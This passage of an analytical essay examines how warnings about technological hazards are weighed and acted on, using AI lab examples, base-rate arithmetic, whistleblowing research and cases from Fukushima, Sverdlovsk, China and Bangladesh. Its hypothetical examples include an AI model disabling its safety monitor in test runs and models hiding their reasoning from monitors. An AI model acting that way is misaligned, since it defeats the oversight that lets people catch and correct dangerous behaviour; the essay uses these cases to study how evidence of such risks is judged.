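A protest against Google in 2025 was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI companies had promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and be open about how they did it. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later. On 30 June, PauseAI supporters demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused the company of breaking its promise. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making a similar accusation.

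The protesters compared what Google had promised with what it had published and when, which required no leak from inside the company. In the spring, journalists had already noticed the delay in publishing the report, so the protest drew more attention to a known problem. The parliamentarians' letter suggests that this worked. Google said that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through safety testing. It had also labelled the first release experimental, which left room for dispute about when the report was due.

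The missing report showed that outsiders had to take Gemini's safety on trust, and that a company might not keep a promise nobody could enforce. It didn't show that Gemini was dangerous. Almost anyone can easily check for this kind of failure, but only if the company has made a specific promise and a public event determines when the report is due. An internal model has no release date, so outsiders can't tell that its safety report is late unless the lab has promised to report on internal use and reveals when that use begins.

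### The data centre votes

Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI and other online services, attracts far more people than the marches. In November 2026 American voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

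These results contain almost no information about whether particular models are safe. The measures concerned buildings, and the typical objections are about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Neighbours may well notice problems of this kind that a developer hasn't disclosed. But people can cast the same vote because they expect AI to cause a catastrophe or because they want a quiet street, and the exit poll can't distinguish these motives because it covered AI and data centres together.

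Congress has mostly responded to the two subjects separately. One bill would make data centres disclose their emissions and their use of energy and water. Another, which the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance on 9 November, includes protections for electricity customers. Neither would require a lab to reveal safety test results. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

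The votes could still affect model safety by changing who holds power. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Blocking enough data centres might also slow the training of new models, whatever the voters' reasons.

A data centre, like a nuclear reactor, needs approval from a public body, and local people can object to the application. Ford could use the Pilgrim application to question the reactor's safety because safety was part of the licensing decision. But a planning board deciding on a data centre would normally have no reason to ask what a lab intends to train there, and no authority to demand its test records.

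### Does protest spread unfounded fear?

Critics of protest argue that it frightens people about the wrong things. The campaign against GM crops supports their argument, since fear spread after unrelated events and Europe gave up a technology that turned out to be safe to eat. Scientists made the same complaint about recombinant DNA. According to Distillations, the geneticist James Watson called the researchers' own moratorium "a silly emotional response". Unfounded fear also takes up officials' time, and people who have heard several exaggerated warnings may ignore a true one.

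Kendall argued at the reactor hearing that public alarm can make officials ask questions that insiders are then free to answer. He accepted that the experts at Oak Ridge knew far more about reactors than he did, but said they weren't being heard and that outsiders could speak more freely. Rittenhouse's example supports this argument, because he gave his 28 names only when Cherry pressed him for evidence.

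Alarm can be useful even when it is mistaken. In Cambridge, it led to a careful inquiry that concluded the research could go ahead, and the mayor, who had wanted a ban, accepted the result. In the GM campaign, by contrast, a supermarket could drop GM ingredients because its customers disliked them, without anyone establishing whether the ingredients were harmful.

The argument therefore depends on someone having the power to get answers. OpenAI could apparently refuse to answer two members of Congress who wrote to it after the Hugging Face intrusion. The AEC's witnesses, by contrast, were questioned at a formal hearing, and Cherry already had their memos.

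## Telling true warnings from false alarms

Even an official with the power to demand answers can't pursue every warning. Most warnings may be wrong even when the people giving them are honest and fairly accurate, because real hazards can be rare among the things that worry people.

Suppose that 1,000 conditions at AI labs look suspicious and 20 of them are real hazards. Reporters flag 80% of the real hazards and 10% of the rest, so they report 16 real hazards and 98 harmless conditions. An official who receives one of these 114 reports should think there is a 14% chance that the hazard is real (16 ÷ 114), even though the reporters ignored 90% of the harmless conditions.

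If a second, equally accurate person independently examines the same conditions, both people will flag about 13 of the same real hazards (80% of 16) and 10 of the same harmless conditions (10% of 98). A hazard that both report therefore has about a 57% chance of being real. A third independent report would raise the chance to 91%.

Whether the official should act at 14% depends on the cost of acting. If pausing a project costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of harm from a real hazard, a pause makes sense only when the chance of a hazard is above 20%. The official could reasonably refuse to order a pause after one report but order one after two. Spending $100,000 to send an engineer to investigate would be worthwhile after one report, provided the agency has enough engineers. The nuclear regulator can do this more easily than the road safety regulator, which receives hundreds of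 complaints a day.

### Reports that share a source

The rise from 14% to 57% depends on the second reporter being independent. Suppose both reporters belong to the same group chat, and half the time the second repeats what the first said. The second will flag 90% of the real hazards that the first flagged, but also 55% of the harmless conditions that the first flagged. The chance that the hazard is real rises only to 21%. If the second always repeats the first, the chance stays at 14%, no matter how many other people repeat the report.

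Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a large group of related sources can be worth only a few independent ones. In the simplest case, n equally good estimates whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent estimates. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. If r is 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two.

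People often fail to make this adjustment. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers produced estimates, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants saw these four numbers. Others saw the 12 and its average with each of the other numbers (10.5, 11 and 6). They could have worked out the original estimates, but many averaged the numbers they saw and got about 9.9, which counts the 12 several times. The mistake almost disappeared when there were fewer messages, and most people avoided it after seeing both versions of the task. An official who asks each reporter "how do you know?" may avoid the same mistake.

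Staff at frontier AI labs get much of their information from the same sources. According to The Irish Times, employees of several labs were discussing AI risk in encrypted chats and at private dinners in September 2026, and some joked that they had lost count of their group chats and the open letters they had signed. They may all be right about an alarming test result, but it is still one piece of evidence, no matter how many of them mention it.

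Reports can also lose their value when people decide whether to speak by guessing what others will do. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models victims deciding whether to accuse an abuser. When the punishment is severe, each victim has more reason to report if others are likely to, and the reports can reveal almost nothing about what the abuser did. One remedy in the model is to reduce the punishment.

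### Counting false alarms

The 2% rate of real hazards in the example is invented, and nobody has measured the true rate for AI. In other fields, researchers have tried to count false alarms. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They judged that only four of the 88 were in fact false alarms.

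The cases came from searches for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and from interviews with experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. This judgement was based on international scientific reviews where these existed, then national reviews, then journal articles.

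| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

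Hansen and Tickner concluded that people worry too much about false alarms. Their count of false alarms is weak support for this, partly because of how they defined the term. For example, the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong and led British parents to vaccinate fewer children, but it didn't count as a false alarm because governments kept recommending the vaccine. That definition makes sense in a study of over-regulation. But most protests and complaints never lead to regulation, so a study of warnings would have to include the MMR scare.

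Another objection concerns the verdicts. The chapter builds on an earlier article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that the article had labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence of a real danger from dioxin. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

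The 88 cases are also a selected sample, because people remembered them and argued about them in print. Complaints that an inspector quickly dismissed would not have drawn that attention. The figure of four out of 88 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often an ordinary warning is wrong. Cases in which nobody acted are hard to score, since an absence of known harm may mean that there was no hazard or that nobody looked for the harm. When someone does act, a successful precaution prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary.

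Allan Mazur, a sociologist, found many more false alarms in a different sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had compiled in the 1970s, and used a generation of later evidence to judge whether the warnings were valid. Eighteen were valid and 13 were not, a false alarm rate of 42%. Hindsight probably distorted this sample less, because the list was compiled before the outcomes of many cases were known. But these warnings were famous and had already got past editors and often scientists, so the rate among all the reports an agency receives is likely to be higher.

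Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if the warning turns out to be false and the response does harm. In January 1976 a new flu virus, similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918–1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. The US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible on the evidence available, given how many people could have died. A member of the advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but other officials thought distributing it would then take too long. With hindsight, stockpiling would have avoided the deaths.

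### Why an authority might respond less predictably

Independent reports have to come from people who may be afraid to make them. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Chassang and Padró i Miquel analysed what happens when a wrongdoer can threaten the person who might report him, and can see whether the authority acts but can't see the report itself. They found that an authority that responds too strongly to reports can end up receiving none.

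Suppose there are 100 labs, and in each one a single assistant would know if her manager had falsified a safety record. Twenty assistants report something. If the authority inspects only those 20 labs, each manager inspected will know that his assistant reported him. A manager can therefore threaten in advance to fire his assistant if an inspector comes. If the threat works, she stays silent, no inspector comes and he never has to fire her.

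Now suppose the authority inspects 16 of the 20 labs with a report and 16 of the 80 without one. A manager who sees an inspector can be only 50% sure that his assistant reported him. If managers fire an assistant after every inspection, half of the people they fire will have kept quiet. Even if the threat of firing silenced every assistant, the authority would still inspect a fifth of the labs, and their managers would have to fire loyal staff or reveal that they were bluffing. Reporting also adds less to an assistant's risk, because it raises the chance of an inspection from 20% to 80%, an increase of 60 percentage points instead of 100.

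The authority has ignored four reports to achieve this, which would be hard to defend if one of them concerned a dangerous model. It could instead inspect all 20 labs with a report and 20 labs without one. The manager of an inspected lab would still be only 50% sure that someone had reported it, but the authority would have to do eight more inspections.

For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. They told some workers that the survey would automatically record one in five answers as "yes" (J-PAL, *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*), so a worker could blame the system if a supervisor ever saw a "yes".

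The share of workers reporting sexual harassment rose from 1.8% to 7.7%. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to 5.7%, and of threats from 9.9% to 13.5%. The researchers could calculate these shares because they knew how many false answers they had added:

share who meant "yes" = (share recorded as "yes" − 0.2) / 0.8

If the survey records 26% of answers as "yes", about 7.5% of the workers meant it, but nobody can tell which ones. At the rate found for sexual harassment, a recorded "yes" has about a 29% chance of being a real complaint. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) therefore suggests mild responses, such as training or a closer annual review of the supervisor, and says that dismissal would need further investigation.

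*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which adding false answers to a survey worked better than asking directly, though false accusations slightly biased the results. An AI lab could use the method to ask all its staff whether they had seen anyone skip a required safety test. The method would be much less useful to an employee with one urgent warning about one model.

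The Bangladesh survey also revealed a problem with waiting for corroboration. A second person reported sexual harassment in only 8% of the teams where someone had reported it, and the figure for threats was 17%. A second report is very informative in the base-rate example, but an authority that waits for one before acting would miss most cases. It would do better to treat the first report as a reason to look for independent evidence, such as computer logs.

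### What gives a warning weight

The weight of a warning depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning is when the hazard is real than when it isn't. In the base-rate example, reporters flag 80% of real hazards and 10% of harmless conditions, so the ratio is eight. Before any report, the odds that a condition is hazardous are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by eight gives odds of 8 to 49, which is the 14% chance calculated above.

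Documents are usually strong evidence, because fabricating a convincing test record is harder than misremembering a meeting. Specific, testable claims are also valuable, because people who make them risk being proved wrong. If someone says that a model disabled its monitor on 3 March, that day's logs could contradict them, a risk they would mostly avoid by saying only that the lab is reckless.

Personal sacrifice is evidence of sincerity. A researcher who gives up $1 million in shares to speak almost certainly believes what she is saying, though she could still be mistaken. Losing little doesn't prove insincerity, since an anonymous whistleblower may have avoided retaliation only by hiding her identity well.

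Mazur found that warnings based on ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than those from government officials or citizens' groups. There were important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which she wrote as a journalist. Warnings promoted through unusual efforts to get publicity were neither more nor less likely to be true, so an official should probably ignore how many people have viewed a post.

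Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a particular lab's new internal model is disabling its own monitoring, and that the chance was 2% before any warning arrived. The regulator then receives one of these three invented warnings:

| | Test log | Resignation letter | Petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it says | The model disabled its monitor in 3 of 200 runs | The lab "isn't ready for what it is building" | Governments need the power to slow AI development |
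| Who is speaking | An anonymous employee | A senior safety researcher | 1,000 lab employees and three chief executives |
| Documents | Yes | No | No |
| Testable claim | Yes | No | No |
| Personal cost | Unknown | $1 million in shares | Almost none |
| Independence | One source, but the regulator can check the lab's own records | One source, who may be repeating colleagues | Low |
| Expertise | Unknown | High | High |
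| Likelihood ratio (invented) | 50 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that the hazard is real | 51% | 9% | 3% |

The regulator should respond to the test log by immediately demanding the lab's original records. The log could still mislead, because the employee might have left out important context, such as an instruction in the test for the model to disable its monitor. The resignation letter is mainly useful for deciding whom to interview. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, for example, he gave up unvested shares but reported no broken safety promise. If the researcher in the example resigned because she had read the same log, the regulator shouldn't multiply the two ratios, because they rest on the same evidence.

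The petition resembles *Pacing the Frontier* and provides almost no evidence about this particular model. It is better evidence that AI development in general is dangerous, because chief executives rarely volunteer that their products could do great harm. But they might also sign because they want rules that bind their competitors.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

A forecast that AI could kill everyone within ten years is much harder to assess. No existing document can confirm it, and there is no base rate because nothing like it has happened before.

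A sceptic would say that an expert's estimate of 10% is a feeling expressed as a number. Experts in training AI models aren't necessarily experts in how a society would respond to a dangerous one, and people who already fear AI are more likely to join a safety team, where they talk mostly to each other. If a predicted date passes safely, they can say that the danger has only been delayed. If officials multiply even a tiny probability by an enormous harm, they will end up obeying whoever makes the most extreme prediction.

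A worried expert would reply that a catastrophe with no survivors can never have a base rate, so anyone who demands one before acting will never act. The people closest to the models have the most evidence, even if confidentiality keeps them from publishing it. The US National Academies describe Talbot Page's 1978 argument about environmental risks. When the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, Page argued, a "reasonable doubt" about safety may justify action, without proof that harm is more likely than not.

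Page's argument depends on the downsides of the precaution. The National Academies point out that caution protects people only if it doesn't use up resources needed elsewhere or create significant new risks. For example, a pause by American labs might let less careful competitors overtake them, so a sceptic can accept Page's reasoning and still oppose a pause.

The sceptic and the expert can at least agree in advance on what signs they would expect to see before a catastrophe. Suppose the expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the sceptic at 0.1%. They agree that models at several labs are three times as likely to start hiding their reasoning from monitors within a year if the expert's theory is right as if it is wrong. If this happens, the expert's estimate should rise to 25% and the sceptic's to 0.3%. One observation can't settle a disagreement that large, but it would give them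 some evidence for judging the forecast.

People who disagree about a warning may still agree on cheap precautions. Suppose a sceptic values the harm at only $1 trillion, which is far too low for human extinction, and thinks regular inspections would reduce the risk by a tenth. Even with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the inspections would be worth $100 million. Stopping all frontier training for a year would cost far more than that, so the sceptic could support the inspections and still oppose a halt.

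## When warnings work under secretive states and private rules

Inspections reduce risk only if the people who order them want to know the results. Some dangerous technology belongs to states that keep their oversight secret or to companies that enforce their own rules. These states and companies don't have to answer an outsider's questions, so they need some other reason to listen to a warning.

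### Why a closed state might welcome complaints

An authoritarian government has trouble finding out what its officials are doing. A mayor who lets a chemical plant poison a river has reason to tell the capital that the river is clean, and there is no opposition party or free newspaper to contradict him. In *Regularizing Rioting*, Lorentzen uses a formal model and evidence from China to argue that such a government can gain by tolerating, and sometimes encouraging, small protests about narrow economic grievances. The government learns from these protests which groups are becoming dangerously unhappy and which local officials need watching.

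Protest probably gives a government better information when protesters face some risk. If protest were perfectly safe, people would march about minor grievances, and the central government would learn little from any one march. If the police arrested everyone who marched, almost nobody would march. When a government tolerates protest without making it a right, people can't be sure what will happen to them, so those who march anyway probably have a serious complaint. Lorentzen expects protests to be most common where discontent is moderate, because content people have little to march about, and where people are furious a small march could grow into an uprising.

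Written complaints are safer for the ruler, because other citizens don't see them. In an interview with NCUSCR, an American organisation focused on US-China relations, the political scientist Martin Dimitrov pointed out that single-party communist regimes outlast every other kind of dictatorship. He thinks this is partly because citizens volunteer some information, mainly as complaints, and the state collects the rest without asking. In his book *Dictatorship and Information*, he argues that any regime can set up a system to collect information without asking, but only some persuade people to volunteer what they know, and that governments need this volunteered information to deal with discontent before it breaks out.

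Dimitrov writes in *What the Party Wanted to Know* that the Bulgarian Communist Party treated complaints as a "barometer of public opinion". Soviet leaders under Leonid Brezhnev combined complaint letters with opinion polls and reports from the KGB, the security service, and none of the three was enough by itself. *The Case of the Soviet Union During the Brezhnev Era* explains that the KGB tracked dissent, polls measured general satisfaction, and letters showed in detail what people wanted the state to give them.

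Secretive governments do read complaints, but this research is mostly about complaints as a measure of the public mood. Leaders can learn about discontent from a letter asking for a bigger flat even if nobody answers it, but a letter about a cracked reactor is useful only if someone in the ministry understands it and wants the reactor fixed. A ruler with good information may still be unable to act on it. Todor Zhivkov, Bulgaria's leader, lost power even though he knew a great deal about public discontent and about a plot against him within the party leadership.

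A ruler may sometimes be better off not knowing how popular he is. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that heavy repression hides a ruler's popularity from the opposition as well as from the ruler. Opponents who can't tell how many people would join them may never try to overthrow him.

A closed government's incentive to listen also depends on who is accused, so it is likely to be much more interested in warnings about its subordinates than in warnings about itself. If workers say that a factory manager has stolen their wages, the central government can punish the manager and take the credit. It can't do that if they say that it ordered the theft, because it has nobody else to blame and confirming the complaint would only hurt it.

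### Pollution complaints in China

A large field experiment tested what citizens' complaints about subordinates can achieve in China. Since 2013 the central government has required local authorities to publish hourly emissions from the biggest industrial polluters. The monitors send readings automatically, so regulators already know which plants are breaking the limits. In 2019 more than a third of the plants broke the limits at least once.

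In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) randomly divided all 24,620 monitored plants into three groups. About a seventh were a control group, and the researchers did nothing when these plants broke the limits. For about five-sevenths, a volunteer complained privately by sending the local regulator a direct message, using an official website, or phoning the government's hotline or the company. For the remaining seventh, a volunteer complained publicly on Weibo, a social network similar to X, and tagged the regulator. The private and public complaints had essentially the same content.

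The experiment ran from 6 May to 31 December 2020. Each day an algorithm flagged plants that seemed to have exceeded a limit. Environmental science students then checked the readings without knowing which group a plant was in, because a monitor can record a false spike after a plant has stopped production. They judged only 5,366 of the 12,596 apparent violations to be real. Volunteers recruited through three environmental groups filed 2,941 complaints. They filed none against the control group, and they waited until the next week if a plant's violation continued for several days.

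| Change compared with the control group | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance that a plant broke a limit | 24% lower | 62% lower |
| Concentration of sulphur dioxide in air emissions | Slightly lower, possibly by chance | 12.2% lower |
| Chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution | Slightly lower, possibly by chance | 3.7% lower |

A plant in the control group had a 0.94% chance of breaking a limit on any given day. Private complaints reduced this to about 0.71% and public complaints to about 0.36%. These averages include the many plants that never broke a limit and so never received a complaint. Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken limits in the weeks before the experiment.

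Plants could improve quickly because they mostly had the right equipment already. Buntaine and colleagues went along on a few inspections and found that companies sometimes switched their filters off to save energy. Complying would therefore raise these companies' electricity bills but wouldn't require them to build new factories.

### Why publicity mattered when the regulator already knew

The complaints amplified existing information, since every violation was already in the regulator's own data. They showed officials which violations people cared about. Local politicians often tell regulators, unofficially, not to get in the way of production and jobs, but regulators can also lose their careers over a protest. Leniency is the safer choice when nobody complains, and a public complaint makes it riskier. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention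 from economic growth towards preventing unrest.

To test this, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to each of half the Weibo posts, chosen at random. The other posts averaged fewer than one. The extra attention raised the chance of a reply from 15.5% to roughly 22%, doubled the average length of replies and made a documented inspection over 60% more likely. Ten likes is very little attention in a country of 1.4 billion people, so officials must have been reacting to what a post could lead to.

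Officials nearer the end of their five-year terms, when promotions usually happen, responded more strongly to public complaints. This fits the explanation, though the researchers didn't assign officials to terms at random. They also tested other explanations, and found that public complaints didn't prompt other citizens to complain more and that plants didn't appear to tamper with their monitors. Regulators made no measurable extra effort when volunteers threatened in private messages to tell higher officials or newspapers, although the estimates for newspapers were less precise.

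The researchers also tested whether regulators responded to complaints by neglecting other plants, which could have cancelled out any overall gain. They put 95% of plants in some cities into the groups that received complaints, and 70% in others. The remaining plants, which served as controls, did no worse in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was about 3.5% lower in the 95% cities, but this result is statistically weak.

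The experiment is strong evidence that an authoritarian state can respond to public complaints, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Beijing had declared a "war on pollution", set up the hotline and published the data. The volunteers accused companies, and indirectly the local officials who tolerated them, of failing to carry out Beijing's own policy. They needed no secret information, and the researchers heard of no reprisals against them. An insider who reveals what the state or a company wants to hide has none of these advantages.

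### An inspector's letter at Fukushima

Japan is a democracy with a free press, but its oversight of nuclear power in 2000 was closed enough to suppress a report for two years. *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan's Nuclear Collusion* (New York Times, 2011) describes how Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector who had worked for General Electric at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, told the main nuclear regulator about a cracked steam dryer that he believed someone was concealing. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, would have faced expensive repairs if the crack had been disclosed.

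Sugaoka's letter, dated 3 July 2000, gave his real name and address. The regulator asked Tokyo Electric about it the next day, and the company said it couldn't confirm the problem. An inspection in September found nothing. On 25 December the regulator asked again and sent the company documents that carried Sugaoka's name and signature, according to unnamed sources cited in the Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002).

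The regulator then conducted its investigation by exchanging letters with Tokyo Electric (TEPCO), the company under investigation. TEPCO's chronology, *Outline of Related Events*, lists the letters. In June 2001 the regulator suggested that TEPCO ask GE about the dryer, and GE replied in July that the man who had been in charge of it had left the company. The regulator had also asked about a missing wrench, but it named the wrong reactor, and nobody confirmed the mistake until May 2002.

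The case widened because of GE's records. By May 2002 the regulator had asked GE for details directly, and GE told Tokyo Electric that the company might have mishandled 24 other cases. The regulator announced a final total of 29 cases on 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after Sugaoka's letter. Four days later, Tokyo Electric said its chairman and president would resign.

According to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, published by an anti-nuclear group, the regulator said the delay occurred because it had needed time to protect the whistleblower and hadn't known whether it had the right to investigate. The first reason is hard to take seriously because the regulator had given away his name. The second may well be true, since many of the falsified records came from inspections that companies carried out voluntarily.

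A third reason is that the regulator had little to gain from confirming the report. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so a scandal at the country's biggest nuclear company was also a scandal for the ministry. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector* reported that the minister said two years was too long. He reprimanded the agency's chief and five other officials after the agency admitted the leak. The chief offered to give back 10% of one month's salary, according to the Japan Times' *Nuclear safety chief hit for leaking whistle-blower's identity* (2002). An inspector considering a similar report would probably have noticed how little that was for exposing a source.

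Sugaoka's report was true, but the hazard was less dramatic than the scandal. The regulator initially found that six of the 29 cases might have broken technical requirements, that 14 involved no problem, and that none posed a serious direct threat to safety. Nuke Info Tokyo objects that this last judgement relied on Tokyo Electric's own calculations. The cracks didn't cause the 2011 disaster at the same plant, which began with an earthquake and a tsunami. The report revealed that Tokyo Electric had falsified records, and other Japanese electricity companies turned out to have hidden damage too.

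### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In the Soviet Union, the central government itself was responsible for the hazard. In spring 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk that produced anthrax for weapons released spores into the air because maintenance staff had not replaced a filter. At least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the truth came out over the next 15 years.

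A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first brief report that October, and American intelligence analysts went back to their satellite images of the city. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound. By 1980 the US government suspected an accident with a biological weapon, which would mean the Soviet Union was violating a treaty it had signed in 1972. The Soviet government said people had eaten contaminated meat.

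Outsiders couldn't settle the question because they couldn't visit the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA asked to examine the evidence, doubted the American explanation. The reports were mostly second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, and the next year Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the KGB had reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

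The deaths were therefore a public sign of the hazard, but even a capable, independent scientist could misread them while the state controlled the evidence. Meselson changed his mind after Russia admitted his team in 1992 and 1993. They plotted the victims' locations and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

After the accident, the Soviet government continued the programme and moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where scientists developed a deadlier strain. The programme had almost 50 civilian institutes and factories and five military sites, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, and a former deputy director put the total staff at about 70,000. Outsiders learned its full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

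Many people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, but most of them didn't know its real purpose. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, says officials gave each secret activity a "legend", a cover story that made it look peaceful or defensive. A technician growing a dangerous virus might believe she was helping to develop a vaccine. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* adds that the secrecy was stricter than for nuclear weapons, because the biological programme was about to become illegal under international law.

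The legends blocked warnings at the first of the four steps, which is noticing the hazard. Anyone who did understand the work had nowhere in the country to report it, since the military ran the programme and the leadership had approved it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, could safely tell someone only by seeking asylum, which he did at the British embassy in Paris in 1989. British officials questioned him in secret, and the public didn't learn his name until 1994.

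Even a powerful local official could be misled. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about the outbreak. In 1992, as president of Russia, he admitted the accident and ordered an end to the programme. By then the Soviet government that would have taken the blame no longer existed, so Yeltsin could gain from telling the truth in a way his predecessors couldn't.

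### The Bangladesh Accord

Private rules can handle warnings better than either of these governments did. On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories. An engineer said it was unsafe, and a bank on a lower floor sent its staff home. Factory managers ordered their workers back the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Everyone concerned had seen the warning, but the workers couldn't afford to refuse and nobody with authority over the factories stepped in.

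Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected each factory and published its faults and a timetable for fixing them. Workers could refuse to enter a building they thought unsafe, and could complain to the Accord's own staff without going through their managers. The staff investigated complaints and published how they had resolved them.

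The Accord's power came from a contract. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand that had signed had to stop buying from it, which could put it out of business. The brands were bound too, because the unions could take them to arbitration. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands for failing to make sure their suppliers fixed hazards on time. Both settled, one for $2.3 million. The proceedings kept the brands' names confidential, so the brands didn't face the same openness as the factories.

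By the time the Accord handed over its work in Bangladesh in 2020, factories had fixed more than 90% of the faults found in the first inspections. Engineers rather than workers had found most of these faults, so the figure is better evidence for inspection backed by sanctions than for complaints. Complaints were most useful for problems an engineer on an occasional visit would miss, such as a fire exit that managers locked after the engineer left.

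The RMG Sustainability Council, which took over in Bangladesh, kept the inspections and the complaint system but gave factory owners seats on its board alongside the brands and unions. Labour groups worried that this would weaken it, since workers' complaints are usually about factory owners. A separate International Accord began in 2021. It kept the brands' binding commitments and the option of arbitration, and later expanded to Pakistan.

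The American chemical industry tried private rules without penalties. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice for its members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly. One explanation is that companies with poor records joined to look better, knowing they wouldn't be punished for ignoring the code.

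### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions that help a warning succeed when the public can't see how an authority reaches its decisions.

| | Receiver gains from knowing | Reporter's identity is safe | Warning can bypass the accused | Public sees the warning or its result | Receiver can force a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo complaints in China | Yes, by avoiding unrest | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
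| Tokyo Electric | No | No | No | Not for 26 months | The regulator was unsure |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Only abroad | Only abroad | Only in foreign reports until about 1990 | Not from outside |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes, for unions; partly, for brands | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, by contract |

Four cases can't show that each condition is necessary, especially since the two failures lacked nearly all of them. Only the Chinese experiment isolates a single condition, publicity. Private complaints still cut violations by about a quarter, so publicity isn't essential, but public complaints had more than twice the effect.

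The receiver's interest in knowing about a problem probably matters most, because a receiver who wants to know can supply some of the other conditions. If Japan's regulator had wanted to confirm Sugaoka's report, it could have withheld his name and asked GE for its records in 2000. Confidentiality rules didn't help him, since leaking his name already violated government policy. The US regulator has firmer procedures for protecting sources, but it also has no duty to promote nuclear power.

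Publicity can replace some of that interest by creating consequences for ignoring a warning, but it can't replace evidence. Newspapers around the world reported the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1980, and the Soviet government offered another explanation that outsiders couldn't disprove.

### American labs under voluntary rules

At an American AI lab, the people who receive a warning often lose by confirming it. Leaders benefit from hearing about a flaw that would embarrass them after release, but much less from hearing that they should delay the release. The OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face intrusion wrote to executives who wanted the tests finished quickly. In effect, those executives were investigating and judging a complaint against themselves.

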